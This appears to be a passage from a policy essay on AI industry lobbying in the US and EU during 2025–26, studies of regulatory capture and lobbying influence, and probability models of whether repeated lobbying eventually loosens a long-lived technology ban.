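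In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a huge budget bill. Putting deregulation in a large budget bill had worked for private derivatives in 2000, but it failed this time because state officials and child-safety groups noticed. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The moratorium's supporters had warned that state laws would make America lose the AI race to China, a race that also helped to justify looser nuclear rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that it fails even as a way to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules gets a lead that soon disappears, while the risks remain. Believers in the race could reply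 that when the lead is narrow, every month of delay does more harm. Abiri answers that good regulation often causes little delay and can even help companies by removing uncertainty. Whether it does depends on the particular rule, which people who make the race argument usually don't address.

President Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his attempts. In December 2025 he signed an order that created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband grants. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override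 laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued each time that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's law.

Colorado changed its law before any court settled this. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers to guard against discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group said it had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original, and the state had already postponed it once.

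A compromise bill in Congress, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June version by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that that version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

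In November 2026 Trahan called for federal rules that would act only as a floor. Suppose the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious accident, while one state gave them 3 days and another gave them 30. Ordinary pre-emption would replace both state deadlines with the federal one, whereas a floor would replace only the 30-day deadline. With a floor, the companies would lose most of what they wanted from a national rulebook. Many real rules are harder to rank than deadlines, so somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

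### The European delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires companies to manage risks, keep records and let humans oversee "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the EU agreed to one. Most of the high-risk duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery start in August 2028.

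The companies got much of what they asked for, but the delay also made practical sense because the technical standards for meeting the duties were late. Enforcing the duties without those standards would have left firms guessing how to comply. The delay did not affect the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025 and matter more for catastrophic risks.

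Critics see industry influence at several earlier stages. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations into the industry's outsized role in writing the standards, and reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. It also notes that a code of practice for general-purpose models got weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional. Companies that help write the standards have some influence over when the standards are ready, which gives them an opportunity to cause a delay, but nobody has shown that they deliberately did so.

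### What the campaign had won by December 2026

| Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Pre-emption by the president or an agency | No court had yet endorsed it |
| Pre-emption by Congress | Pending, with the leading bill moving towards a floor |
| A lighter law in Colorado | Won in May 2026 |
| A pause in the EU's high-risk duties | Won, for 12 to 16 months |
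| A friendlier Congress | Mostly lost in November 2026 |

The industry got poor results from its political spending where voters were watching. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The industry's two clear gains came from a state legislature and from Brussels, on technical questions that few voters follow. Two gains are too few to establish a pattern, and each has an explanation besides lobbying.

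States kept passing AI laws. California enacted a safety law for the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating much lower fines. Peltzman's model predicts this sort of compromise.

Neither side can now easily pass a federal law. The new House is unlikely to approve the pre-emption that Leading the Future wants. Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any strict new rules would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono hopes the result will be a light-touch compromise. If Congress deadlocks instead, the state laws will stay in force.

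### Research on capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), an early study of the industry's influence, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and seven named the cultural capture that Kwak described. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. These are the opinions of a small group, and the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. The emphasis on agenda-setting is still useful, because researchers who look only for weakened rules will miss the subjects that the industry kept off the agenda.

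Birhane and colleagues listed 27 methods of capture, from bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification they recorded was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

The count of 249 depends heavily on which articles were chosen. Twenty-five of the 100 came from a collection the researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion.

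The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be wrong but doesn't turn a rule-maker towards the industry's interest. Birhane and colleagues measured how often journalists reported certain kinds of conduct, and they say their results don't show that this conduct affected policy.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical information in the public comments that agencies invite. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of the same length.

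Businesses included fewer citations than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies using public comments alone to swamp regulators with evidence. They also point out that businesses' low citation counts are at odds with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based" policy.

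The study measures only the content of comments, and an agency might ignore a well-sourced comment from a university and act on a phone call from a company. A firm's advantage may also come from information it doesn't disclose, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, so a firm that cites few sources could have little influence or a lot.

### When a leading firm wants safety rules

Most of this campaign was for weaker rules, so any capture would be corrosive. In 2025 the philosopher Thomas Metcalf raised a different worry, that leading firms could capture AI safety rules. Stigler's theory suggests how this could happen. Suppose a law requires a safety audit costing $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to close. The large company might then support the requirement even if the audit did nothing for safety.

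Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar argument about technology law in general. He expects the largest companies to shape any rules written for a specific technology, and would rather leave most problems to courts applying old laws on fraud and injury. Relying on courts works when a victim can sue and the company can pay. It offers little protection against a disaster that kills the victims or costs more than the company is worth. Some of the largest companies also want no special rules, so choosing to have none is neither neutral nor free of their influence.

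Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to protect large companies from start-ups. The split between the two networks also counts against the simplest version of the worry. If safety rules reliably helped the leading firms, OpenAI's president would have little reason to help pay for the campaign against those rules.

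Anthropic could still gain more than its rivals from a particular rule, such as one requiring tests it already runs. Its support for regulation may be sincere, self-interested or both, and we can't tell which from the size of its donations. The content of a rule is better evidence. A duty to report accidents is useful to the public whoever lobbied for it, but a rule that only one company's testing method could satisfy would look like capture.

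A technology ban could go wrong in the same way. Like Yandle's bootleggers, a company that already owned the most powerful machine allowed might campaign against loosening the ban, even after good evidence showed that a better machine was safe.

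## What decided the outcome in these cases

The decisions about reactors, medicines, banks and other subjects differed in many ways at once. The table compares nine of these decisions. Each would have allowed more than the old rules did, or allowed the same things sooner.

| Decision | Who gained | Who bore the risk | Was the risk visible? | Who opposed it | Who decided | If nobody acted | Undoing it | Result |
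|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor test rules, 2025 | Reactor start-ups | Workers and neighbours | No | Outside critics, afterwards | Energy Department, in private | Stricter rules stayed | Easy before an accident | Loosened |
| Drug-review deadlines, 1992 | Drug companies, patients | Patients | Only years later | Few people | Congress and the FDA | Slow reviews continued | Possible every five years | Faster approvals |
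| Private derivatives, 2000 | Large banks | Taxpayers, borrowers | No | The CFTC's former chair | Congress, in a spending bill | Legal uncertainty continued | Took ten years and a crisis | Loosened |
| Mid-sized banks, 2018 | About two dozen banks | Depositors, other banks | No | A minority in Congress | Congress, then the Federal Reserve | Stricter rules stayed | Possible | Loosened |
| Gene splicing, 1979–82 | Researchers, biotechnology firms | Laboratory workers, the public | Feared but never seen | Some scientists and activists | NIH director | Guidelines stayed | Easy unless a germ escaped | Loosened |
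| Supersonic flight, 2025–26 | Aircraft start-ups | People under flight paths | Yes, as noise | Few people so far | FAA | Ban stays | Easy | Repeal proposed |
| Commercial whaling, since 1982 | Whaling countries | Whales | Yes | Many governments, campaigners | Three quarters of members voting | Moratorium stays | Needs another three-quarters vote | Moratorium held, with outlets |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | AI companies | AI users, the public | Partly | State officials, child-safety groups | Senate | State laws stayed | New act of Congress | Rejected |
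| Delay to the EU's AI Act, 2026 | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Job applicants and others | Hardly | Civil society groups | EU legislators | Duties started on time | Ends by itself | Loosened for a time |

The industry got most of what it wanted in six of the nine decisions. Whalers and AI companies failed in two others, where organised opponents knew about the vote in advance. The decision on supersonic flight is still pending.

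In eight of the nine cases, the stricter arrangement would have continued, or started on time, if nobody had acted. Officials still loosened five of those eight, so a default that favours restriction does not explain the difference. The number of people who had to agree to a change varied much more. The NIH director could act alone to relax the gene-splicing guidelines, while ending the whaling moratorium takes three quarters of the votes.

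### Money and the status quo

These nine decisions are not a random sample, so they need checking against a study that used one. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They picked organisations from federal lobbying records, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last issue that had crossed their desk. This brought in dull issues that journalists ignore, such as what social workers earn for visiting nursing homes. They followed each issue for about four years.

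After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had still not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the sides on each issue and found that the side with more resources won about half the time (45% to 56%, depending on which resource they measured).

They explain this mainly by competition. When a rich group pushes for a change, another rich group usually resists it, and most coalitions contain both rich and poor members. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Of those, the richer side got at least some change in five of the 12 cases where it wanted change, and kept things as they were in six of the seven where it wanted no change.

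Money therefore seems to help defenders more than challengers, which is good for a ban that has rich supporters. A ban without them resembles the twelve lopsided issues, of which defenders lost five, and that is a high loss rate for a ban that has to last.

Another reason to be careful with the result is that rich groups had often won earlier rounds, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, so the status quo already suited them. Banks, for example, collected fees on student loans that the government guaranteed, and only had to prevent change. Under a new technology ban, would-be builders would have won nothing yet, so they would have more reason to spend heavily on changing the rule.

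The status quo is also hard to change in Washington for reasons that might not apply to an amendment body. A proposal needs a champion, then the support of committee chairs, party leaders and both chambers of Congress, all of whom have more urgent things to do. Lack of attention was the first obstacle for many of the lobbyists in the study. An amendment body that met only to discuss the ban would have time for every request, and if it decided by simple majority, a builder would need to win only one majority vote. Being the status quo would then protect the ban much less than it protects an ordinary American law.

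The president had more influence on the outcome than the richest lobby. Defenders of a typical policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, but only 29% when it was. This fits the reactor case, where presidential orders swayed an agency that Congress had designed to be independent. It also suggests that a builder would do better to win over one powerful member of an amendment body than to spread its money among all the members.

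### Public opinion and organised groups

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a more pessimistic study of American policy. They used 1,779 survey questions about federal policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They then compared three possible influences: the views of people with middle incomes, those of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

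The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when tested alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. That coefficient fell to 0.03 when the model also included the affluent and interest groups, which had coefficients of 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no influence of their own and got what they wanted mainly when the affluent wanted it too.

Bashir (2015) showed that this method can easily miss the influence of average citizens, because the two income groups want such similar things that it is hard to tell whose views matter. In simulated data where average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, the method estimated it at essentially zero in more than a fifth of trials. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53%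 of the 185 proposals on which the groups disagreed. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle-income group favoured.

The newest criticism is of an analysis in which Gilens used the same data but looked only at proposals that one income group liked much more than another. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, argues that this creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of proposals in each row.

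| | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the rich prefer | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Proposals the poor prefer | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each pair of rows, the government adopts proposals more often when more of the poor support them. Across all four rows, however, it adopts 30% of proposals on average whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them, so the opinion of the poor seems irrelevant. Support among the rich still seems to matter.

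These numbers would fit a government that listens only to the rich, but also one that listens equally to both groups, if the proposals the rich prefer are easier to pass for some other reason. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show which group has more influence. He did find that policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he allowed for the positions of business groups.

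Gilens and Enns had already debated how much it matters that the groups usually agree. Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ended up about where it would if officials represented only the middle class. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the groups' preferences overlapped too little to satisfy middle-income Americans. With a technology ban, the overlap would do little to protect the public, because the builders and the public would disagree about the one thing the amendment body decides.

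The affluent people in these studies are also a poor stand-in for would-be builders. Enns notes that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to count as affluent. The results on interest groups are more relevant. Gilens and Page estimated that a proposal had a 16% chance of adoption when five powerful groups strongly opposed it and none favoured it, and a 47% chance when the groups were strongly in favour.

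Business groups seemed to have more influence than mass-membership groups such as unions, but Bashir points out that this was because the study counted more of them. Individually, the two kinds of group had roughly equal influence. If that is right, adding a few serious organisations to the side defending a ban could help a good deal.

This conflicts less with the study of 98 issues than it first appears to. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few leading groups' positions affect policy even though the total money on each side cancels out.

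### Attention

Voters can defend a ban only if they know that somebody is trying to loosen it. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to mass layoffs, but the public rarely paid attention to the rules, and organised managers got to write them. Culpepper attributes their influence to their skill at lobbying and legislators' respect for their expertise, not to their campaign donations.

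The book's main finding is that business has less power over an issue the more the public cares about it. A scandal can turn a technical issue into a public one, as the collapse of the energy company Enron did with the rules on accountants' conflicts of interest.

Several of the nine decisions fit this well. Few voters knew about the derivatives law or the Energy Department's new directives, whereas the moratorium on state AI laws became the subject of a public fight and was defeated. The drug deadlines do not fit, because the AIDS activists' protests helped the drug companies. Publicity helps whichever side the public sympathises with, so a builder whose machine might cure a disease could want as much of it as possible.

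Business can also win in public. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business groups lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration but defeated an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small firms.

Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between salience and policy change across their four levels of salience, although policy changed within four years on 19 of the 34 issues with higher salience, compared with 21 of the 64 with low or moderate salience. This doesn't contradict Culpepper, who asked whether business got its way, because a policy change can also tighten the rules. But it does mean that publicity doesn't guarantee stability, since it may help people pass a ban and then, some years later, help others repeal it.

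### Organised opponents and respectable allies

Trumbull (2012) argues in *Strength in Numbers* that diffuse interests win quite often, although Olson's theory implies that they should usually lose because they cannot organise. In Trumbull's view, their main problem is persuading legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, rather than organising. They do this by forming what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists join with regulators or part of an industry around a story about the public good, such as protecting people from harm. His case studies from several countries, covering retail, consumer credit, medicines and farming, show that diffuse interests can win, but they don't provide a success rate that could be used to estimate a ban's chances.

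The counts from the study of 98 issues are small. Business beat labour unions on nine of the eleven issues where they were on opposite sides. Against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations, business acting alone won only nine out of sixteen, even though citizen groups spent on average less than a fifth as much on lobbying as companies did.

A builder can also gain legitimacy from its allies. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, whose members had high long-distance bills. A member of the coalition said it needed to "put a human face on this". These groups also wanted the tax abolished. The campaign still failed during the period studied. Biogen had similar help from the Alzheimer's Association.

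Medicare, which undid much of Biogen's success, had money at stake, and the anti-whaling governments had votes of their own. An opponent with money at stake or a vote seems to affect the outcome more than many worried people with neither.

### Information and rivalry between states

In most of the nine cases, officials depended on the industry for some of their information. Manufacturers supplied evidence on quiet supersonic flight, researchers who wanted lighter rules advised on gene splicing, and reactor companies read the new directives before anyone else. Culpepper thinks this deference to expertise gives business a built-in advantage on expert committees.

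Uncertainty about the effects of lifting a ban can also help keep it in place. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policies often needed only to raise doubts, for example by warning that a change might cost more than expected or have unintended effects. Whether doubt favors the ban or the people who want to build the technology depends on who has the burden of proof, which the 1962 drug law changed.

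Governments also loosen rules because they fear losing business to one another. Banks, gene-splicing researchers and AI companies all appealed to this fear, but the appeal doesn't always work. It failed in the Senate's vote on state AI laws.

Capture may work better when a government already depends on a particular firm. Culpepper discusses research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland, which built much of its economy around American technology companies, and Hungary, which did the same with German carmakers. Both countries kept their bargains with these companies through financial crises and political upheaval. But Hungary also imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, because its plans for growth did not depend on them. A member of an amendment body might likewise be much easier to persuade to loosen a ban if the builder's factories were on its territory.

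### What the evidence leaves out

Nine cases are too few to separate this many explanations. The whaling moratorium had a demanding voting rule, determined opponents, a visible harm and a shrinking industry, and any of these might have saved it. Even six yes-or-no features produce 64 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them.

The cases were also easy to find because somebody fought over them or something went wrong. Quiet capture that succeeds leaves few records, so there may be other decisions like the Energy Department's that no journalist has found. Suppose builders make 50 attempts in private and 50 in public, and win all the private ones and 20 of the public ones, for a total of 70 wins in 100. If outsiders find out about all the public attempts but only five of the private ones, they will count 25 wins in 55 and think builders usually lose.

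The large studies have the same problem to some extent. Baumgartner and colleagues asked lobbyists to name an issue, and a lobbyist with something to hide could have named another. Their method also undercounts lawsuits and small regulatory matters that never reach Congress, and a builder might seek a narrow exemption through either. Gilens and Page could study only proposals that a polling company had thought worth asking about. Both studies cover the United States and end in the early 2000s, before super PACs existed.

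None of the nine decisions carried a known risk of a mistake that people would have no chance to learn from. Recent disasters were among the strongest influences for strict rules in the historical cases, but the defenders of a technology ban might have none to point to.

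## Whether repeated attempts must succeed in the end

Policy stayed the same for four years on most of the 98 Washington issues. But a technology ban might have to last for centuries, and over that time even a small yearly chance of being loosened can add up to a near certainty.

Defenders of wild land have long worried that repeated attempts may eventually succeed. High Country News' *Power politics conservation style* recalls the American conservationist David Brower's remark that no environmental victories are permanent. A developer who loses a vote can try again the next year, and a single win can destroy a forest for good. Would-be builders of a banned technology could likewise lobby the amendment body again after each defeat, so the ban's defenders would have to win every time.

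Suppose the amendment body has a chance *p* of loosening the ban in any one year. The ban survives one year with chance 1 − *p*, two years with chance (1 − *p*)², and *n* years with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The builders' chance of at least one win within *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the builders have a 1% chance of defeating the ban each year, they have about a 63% chance of defeating it within a century and a 99.996% chance within a thousand years.

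| Yearly chance of loosening | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making the amendment body ten times harder to persuade only delays the loosening of a ban about tenfold. This matters for AI-enforced bans because they might last for millions of years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a ban would need a yearly chance of loosening below about seven in ten million. An AI guardian would probably also enforce several bans. If it enforced ten, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being loosened in a given year, the chance that at least one would be loosened that year is about 1%.

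### When the chances stop adding up

The formula assumes that *p* never changes. Suppose instead that it is 1% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The builders then have a 10% chance of winning in the first ten years and a 14% chance of winning in the first twenty. However long they keep lobbying, their chance never exceeds about 18%.

Whether the ban can last forever depends on the sum of the yearly chances of loosening. In this example the decades contribute 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which never adds up to more than 20%. The ban has a real chance of lasting forever if the sum stays below some limit and no single year makes loosening certain, but if the sum grows without limit, the builders must win eventually. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about lifespans in general in *The Lindy Effect* (2023).

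Eventual success can take a very long time, though. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These chances add up without limit, so the builders are certain to win in the end. But after a million years, their chance of having won is only about 13%.

### What moves the yearly chance

The argument for inevitability therefore needs a reason to think that *p* won't fall quickly towards zero. One possible reason is that the banned technology becomes more valuable. In the lottery model of lobbying, a builder with $10 billion at stake has a two-thirds chance of beating a company with $5 billion at stake. If the builder's stake grows by 2% a year and the company's doesn't grow, the builder's chance reaches about 94% after a century. But if general economic growth raises both stakes at the same rate, the chance stays at two thirds.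 For growth to doom a ban, the technology has to gain value faster than whatever its opponents are protecting.

Fading memory also raises *p*, as the banking cycle suggests, and strict enforcement may make people forget faster by preventing the small accidents that would remind them of the danger. Once nobody alive remembers the original scare, *p* should level off. This doesn't help the defenders, because the formula only requires *p* to be constant.

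New substitutes, by contrast, can lower *p*. If a permitted machine does most of the same work, the builder's stake might fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, which would reduce the builder's chance of beating the $5 billion company to 17%. The makers of the new machine also have a reason to defend the ban. Obsolescence, which may have helped the whaling moratorium, is probably the most plausible way for *p* to keep falling for centuries, but nobody can count on it, because the same progress might make the banned machine cheaper to build.

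Better knowledge of the risk can raise or lower *p*. Loosening becomes less likely if a study finds the danger worse than the founders feared, and more likely if it finds the danger milder. A settled result tends to change *p* once, after which *p* stays at its new level.

### Whether each attempt is a fresh chance

The formula assumes that the chance of loosening the ban is the same every year, whatever happened in earlier years. Suppose instead that the founders' amendment body is equally likely to be stubborn, with practically no chance of giving way, or pliable, with a 2% chance each year, and nobody knows which. The chance that it loosens the ban in the first year is 1%, as before. But over a thousand years the builders' chance is only about 50%, because they almost always win against a pliable body and almost never against a stubborn one. After a century of failure, they should suspect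 that the body is stubborn.

Ord works out a more general version, in which the yearly chance is constant but unknown. Each year that something survives is evidence that its chance of ending is low, so the best estimate falls even though the actual chance hasn't changed. The simplest case is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which assumes that every possible yearly chance is equally likely at the start. After *n* years without a loosening, the chance of one in the next year is then 1/(*n* + 2). The whaling moratorium has lasted about 40 years, so Laplace's rule gives it a 1 in 42 chance of ending next year and roughly even odds of lasting another 40. The starting assumption is crude, since it gives a new ban a 50% chance of ending in its first year.

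This gives the defenders only limited help. The sum of Laplace's estimates still grows without limit, and the estimates keep falling only if the true chance might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the amendment body always has at least a 0.1% chance of voting for a change, the estimate settles at or above that level, and the builders win in the end. Ord also shows that long survival can remain reassuring when the underlying danger rises over time, but not when it rises exponentially, as the human death rate does in old age. The danger to a ban on a technology whose value compounds every year might rise exponentially for a while, so a hundred years of success would be weak evidence that the ban was safe.

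Attempts are also linked if voters learn nothing from a defeat. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) asked why governments so often reject reforms that would leave most people better off. Their main example was trade, but the logic also applies to lifting a ban. In their numerical example, converted into dollars for 100 voters, a reform would give 60 people $200 each and cost the other 40 $200 each. Forty of the winners already know that they will gain. The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose about $67. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have been glad of it afterwards.

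If supporters call another vote, the reform fails 60 to 40 again, because it never took effect and so nobody has learned anything from it. The result would be the same however often they tried. In this model, *p* is zero for every attempt after the first, unless something else changes.

Reforms that pass by mistake are easier to correct. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, a reform gives 30 people $300 each and costs 70 people $67 each. Ten of the winners know beforehand that they will gain, and the other 90 voters each expect to gain about $15, so everyone votes for the reform. Afterwards, the 70 losers discover that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. The status quo therefore has an advantage even when voters are rational and don't mind taking risks.

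A technology ban would get only part of this protection. Would-be builders know they would gain, and they can lobby. Fernandez and Rodrik accept that their result would disappear if people could turn the strength of their preferences into political influence at no cost. Information can also come from elsewhere, such as a laboratory study or a country outside the arrangement. And correcting a mistaken reform depends on the losers noticing their loss, but they may not notice a small added risk of catastrophe.

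The economist Antonio Ciccone disputed the direction of the bias in a 2004 comment in the *American Economic Review* with the same main title, *Resistance to Reform*. He argued that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start had they known how they would fare. If he is right, a mistaken loosening may last because people have built careers on it.

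In practice, campaigners often try again after a defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 local votes on paying to preserve open land in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. They compared places where a proposal barely failed with those where one barely passed, because little besides luck separated the two groups. Nearly half of the places that barely failed tried again within five years, and more than a quarter passed a later proposal. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

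That is bad news for anyone who defends a ban by one or two votes. But about half of these campaigners did not try again, even though they had just come very close to winning. The gains also seem to tail off over time. Of the proposals that narrowly failed in American state referendums since 1900, many became law within a few decades, but the share then levelled off, and just under 40% were in force a century after the vote. If every failed proposal had kept the same yearly chance of becoming law, the share should have risen more in later decades.

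Cost also limits the number of attempts. A 1% chance of winning $10 billion is worth $100 million. If a serious campaign costs that much, a builder should stop once it thinks its chance is below 1%. Asking for a slightly higher threshold each year is much cheaper, so a builder could keep doing that almost indefinitely.

### Loosening that can be undone

Defenders can try again too. They have to win every time only if a single defeat is permanent, and some defeats are reversed. Congress, for example, undid much of its exemption for private derivatives ten years after granting it.

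Suppose the amendment body has a 1% chance each year of loosening a strict ban and a 9% chance each year of restoring a loosened one. A strict period then lasts 100 years on average and a loose one about 11. If *L* is the share of time that the rules are loose, the moves in the two directions balance in the long run when

1% × (1 − *L*) = 9% × *L*

which gives *L* = 10%. The builders are almost certain to win at some point in a thousand years, yet the strict ban is in force for about 900 of them. For a ban on noisy aircraft, that would be a perfectly good result.

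Suppose each year of loose rules also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that nobody can undo. The rules are loose a tenth of the time, so the average risk is about 0.1% a year. The formula then gives about a 63% chance of a disaster over a thousand years. An exact calculation gives 60%, which is lower because the ban starts out strict and a disaster cuts short some of the loose periods.

| Yearly chance of loosening | Yearly chance of restoring | Share of time loose, without disasters | Irreversible disaster within 1,000 years |
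|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Almost all, in the long run | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 49% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9% | About 1% | 9% |

So the argument for inevitability applies again, this time to disasters instead of votes. Being able to reverse a loosening delays the disaster without ruling it out, but the delay can still be very valuable. In the third row, the amendment body restores the ban after about two years instead of eleven, and the danger falls by more than two thirds even though the builders win just as easily.

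A loosening can become permanent without any disaster. If a state uses an exemption to build weapons that can defeat the AI guardian, a later vote to withdraw the exemption is useless. Published designs are less serious because the guardian can still stop people from building from them, although it would have to watch more people.

### Why an exemption can be hard to withdraw

The 9% chance of restoring the ban may be too optimistic, because an exemption changes what its holder will pay to keep it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1999, argues that lobbying by the farmers who receive a subsidy doesn't fully explain why it lasts. If those farmers are strong enough to keep the subsidy, they should have been strong enough to get it in the first place, so its introduction doesn't help explain its survival unless something changes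 after it begins.

In Coate and Morris's model, the change is an investment that a firm can't recover. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from a permitted business and could earn $16 million a year from a banned machine. Converting its factory costs $4 million in either direction, and using the machine costs the public $20 million a year in added risk. Before converting, the firm would pay at most $2 million for a one-year exemption, which is the extra $6 million in profit minus the $4 million conversion cost.

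Suppose the amendment body allows the machine for one year during an emergency, and the firm converts. If the exemption is then renewed for another year, the firm will earn $16 million. If not, it will earn $10 million and pay $4 million to convert back. It will therefore pay up to $10 million for the renewal, which exceeds what it would have paid for the exemption before converting by $8 million, or twice the conversion cost.

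An official will also accept less money to exempt a firm once it has converted. Coate and Morris assume an official who cares about both society's wealth and personal wealth. Suppose the official will accept $1 for each $2 that society loses. Exempting an unconverted firm costs society $18 million, so the official wants $9 million, and the firm's $2 million is far too little. Renewing the exemption for a converted firm costs society only $10 million, because renewal saves the cost of converting back. The official then wants $5 million, which the firm will gladly pay. The temporary exemption becomes permanent, even though the danger is the same and nobody is more corrupt than before.

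The result depends heavily on who can lobby. Coate and Morris assume that only the firm can, because each citizen loses too little to organise. They say that an organised public would prevent the harmful policy. If several firms share the benefit, free riding may stop them from paying for it. The effect also disappears if converting costs nothing, so it should be strongest for expensive, specialised factories and weakest for software that a company can quickly switch off.

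The same mechanism can protect a ban. While the ban is in force, firms put their money into permitted businesses, and the firm in the example will offer only $2 million to have the ban lifted. Coate and Morris similarly argue that when international lenders require a government to drop a policy, even a temporary requirement may have lasting effects, because firms rearrange their businesses in the meantime. A ban that survives its first few decades might be easier to defend, which would lower *p*.

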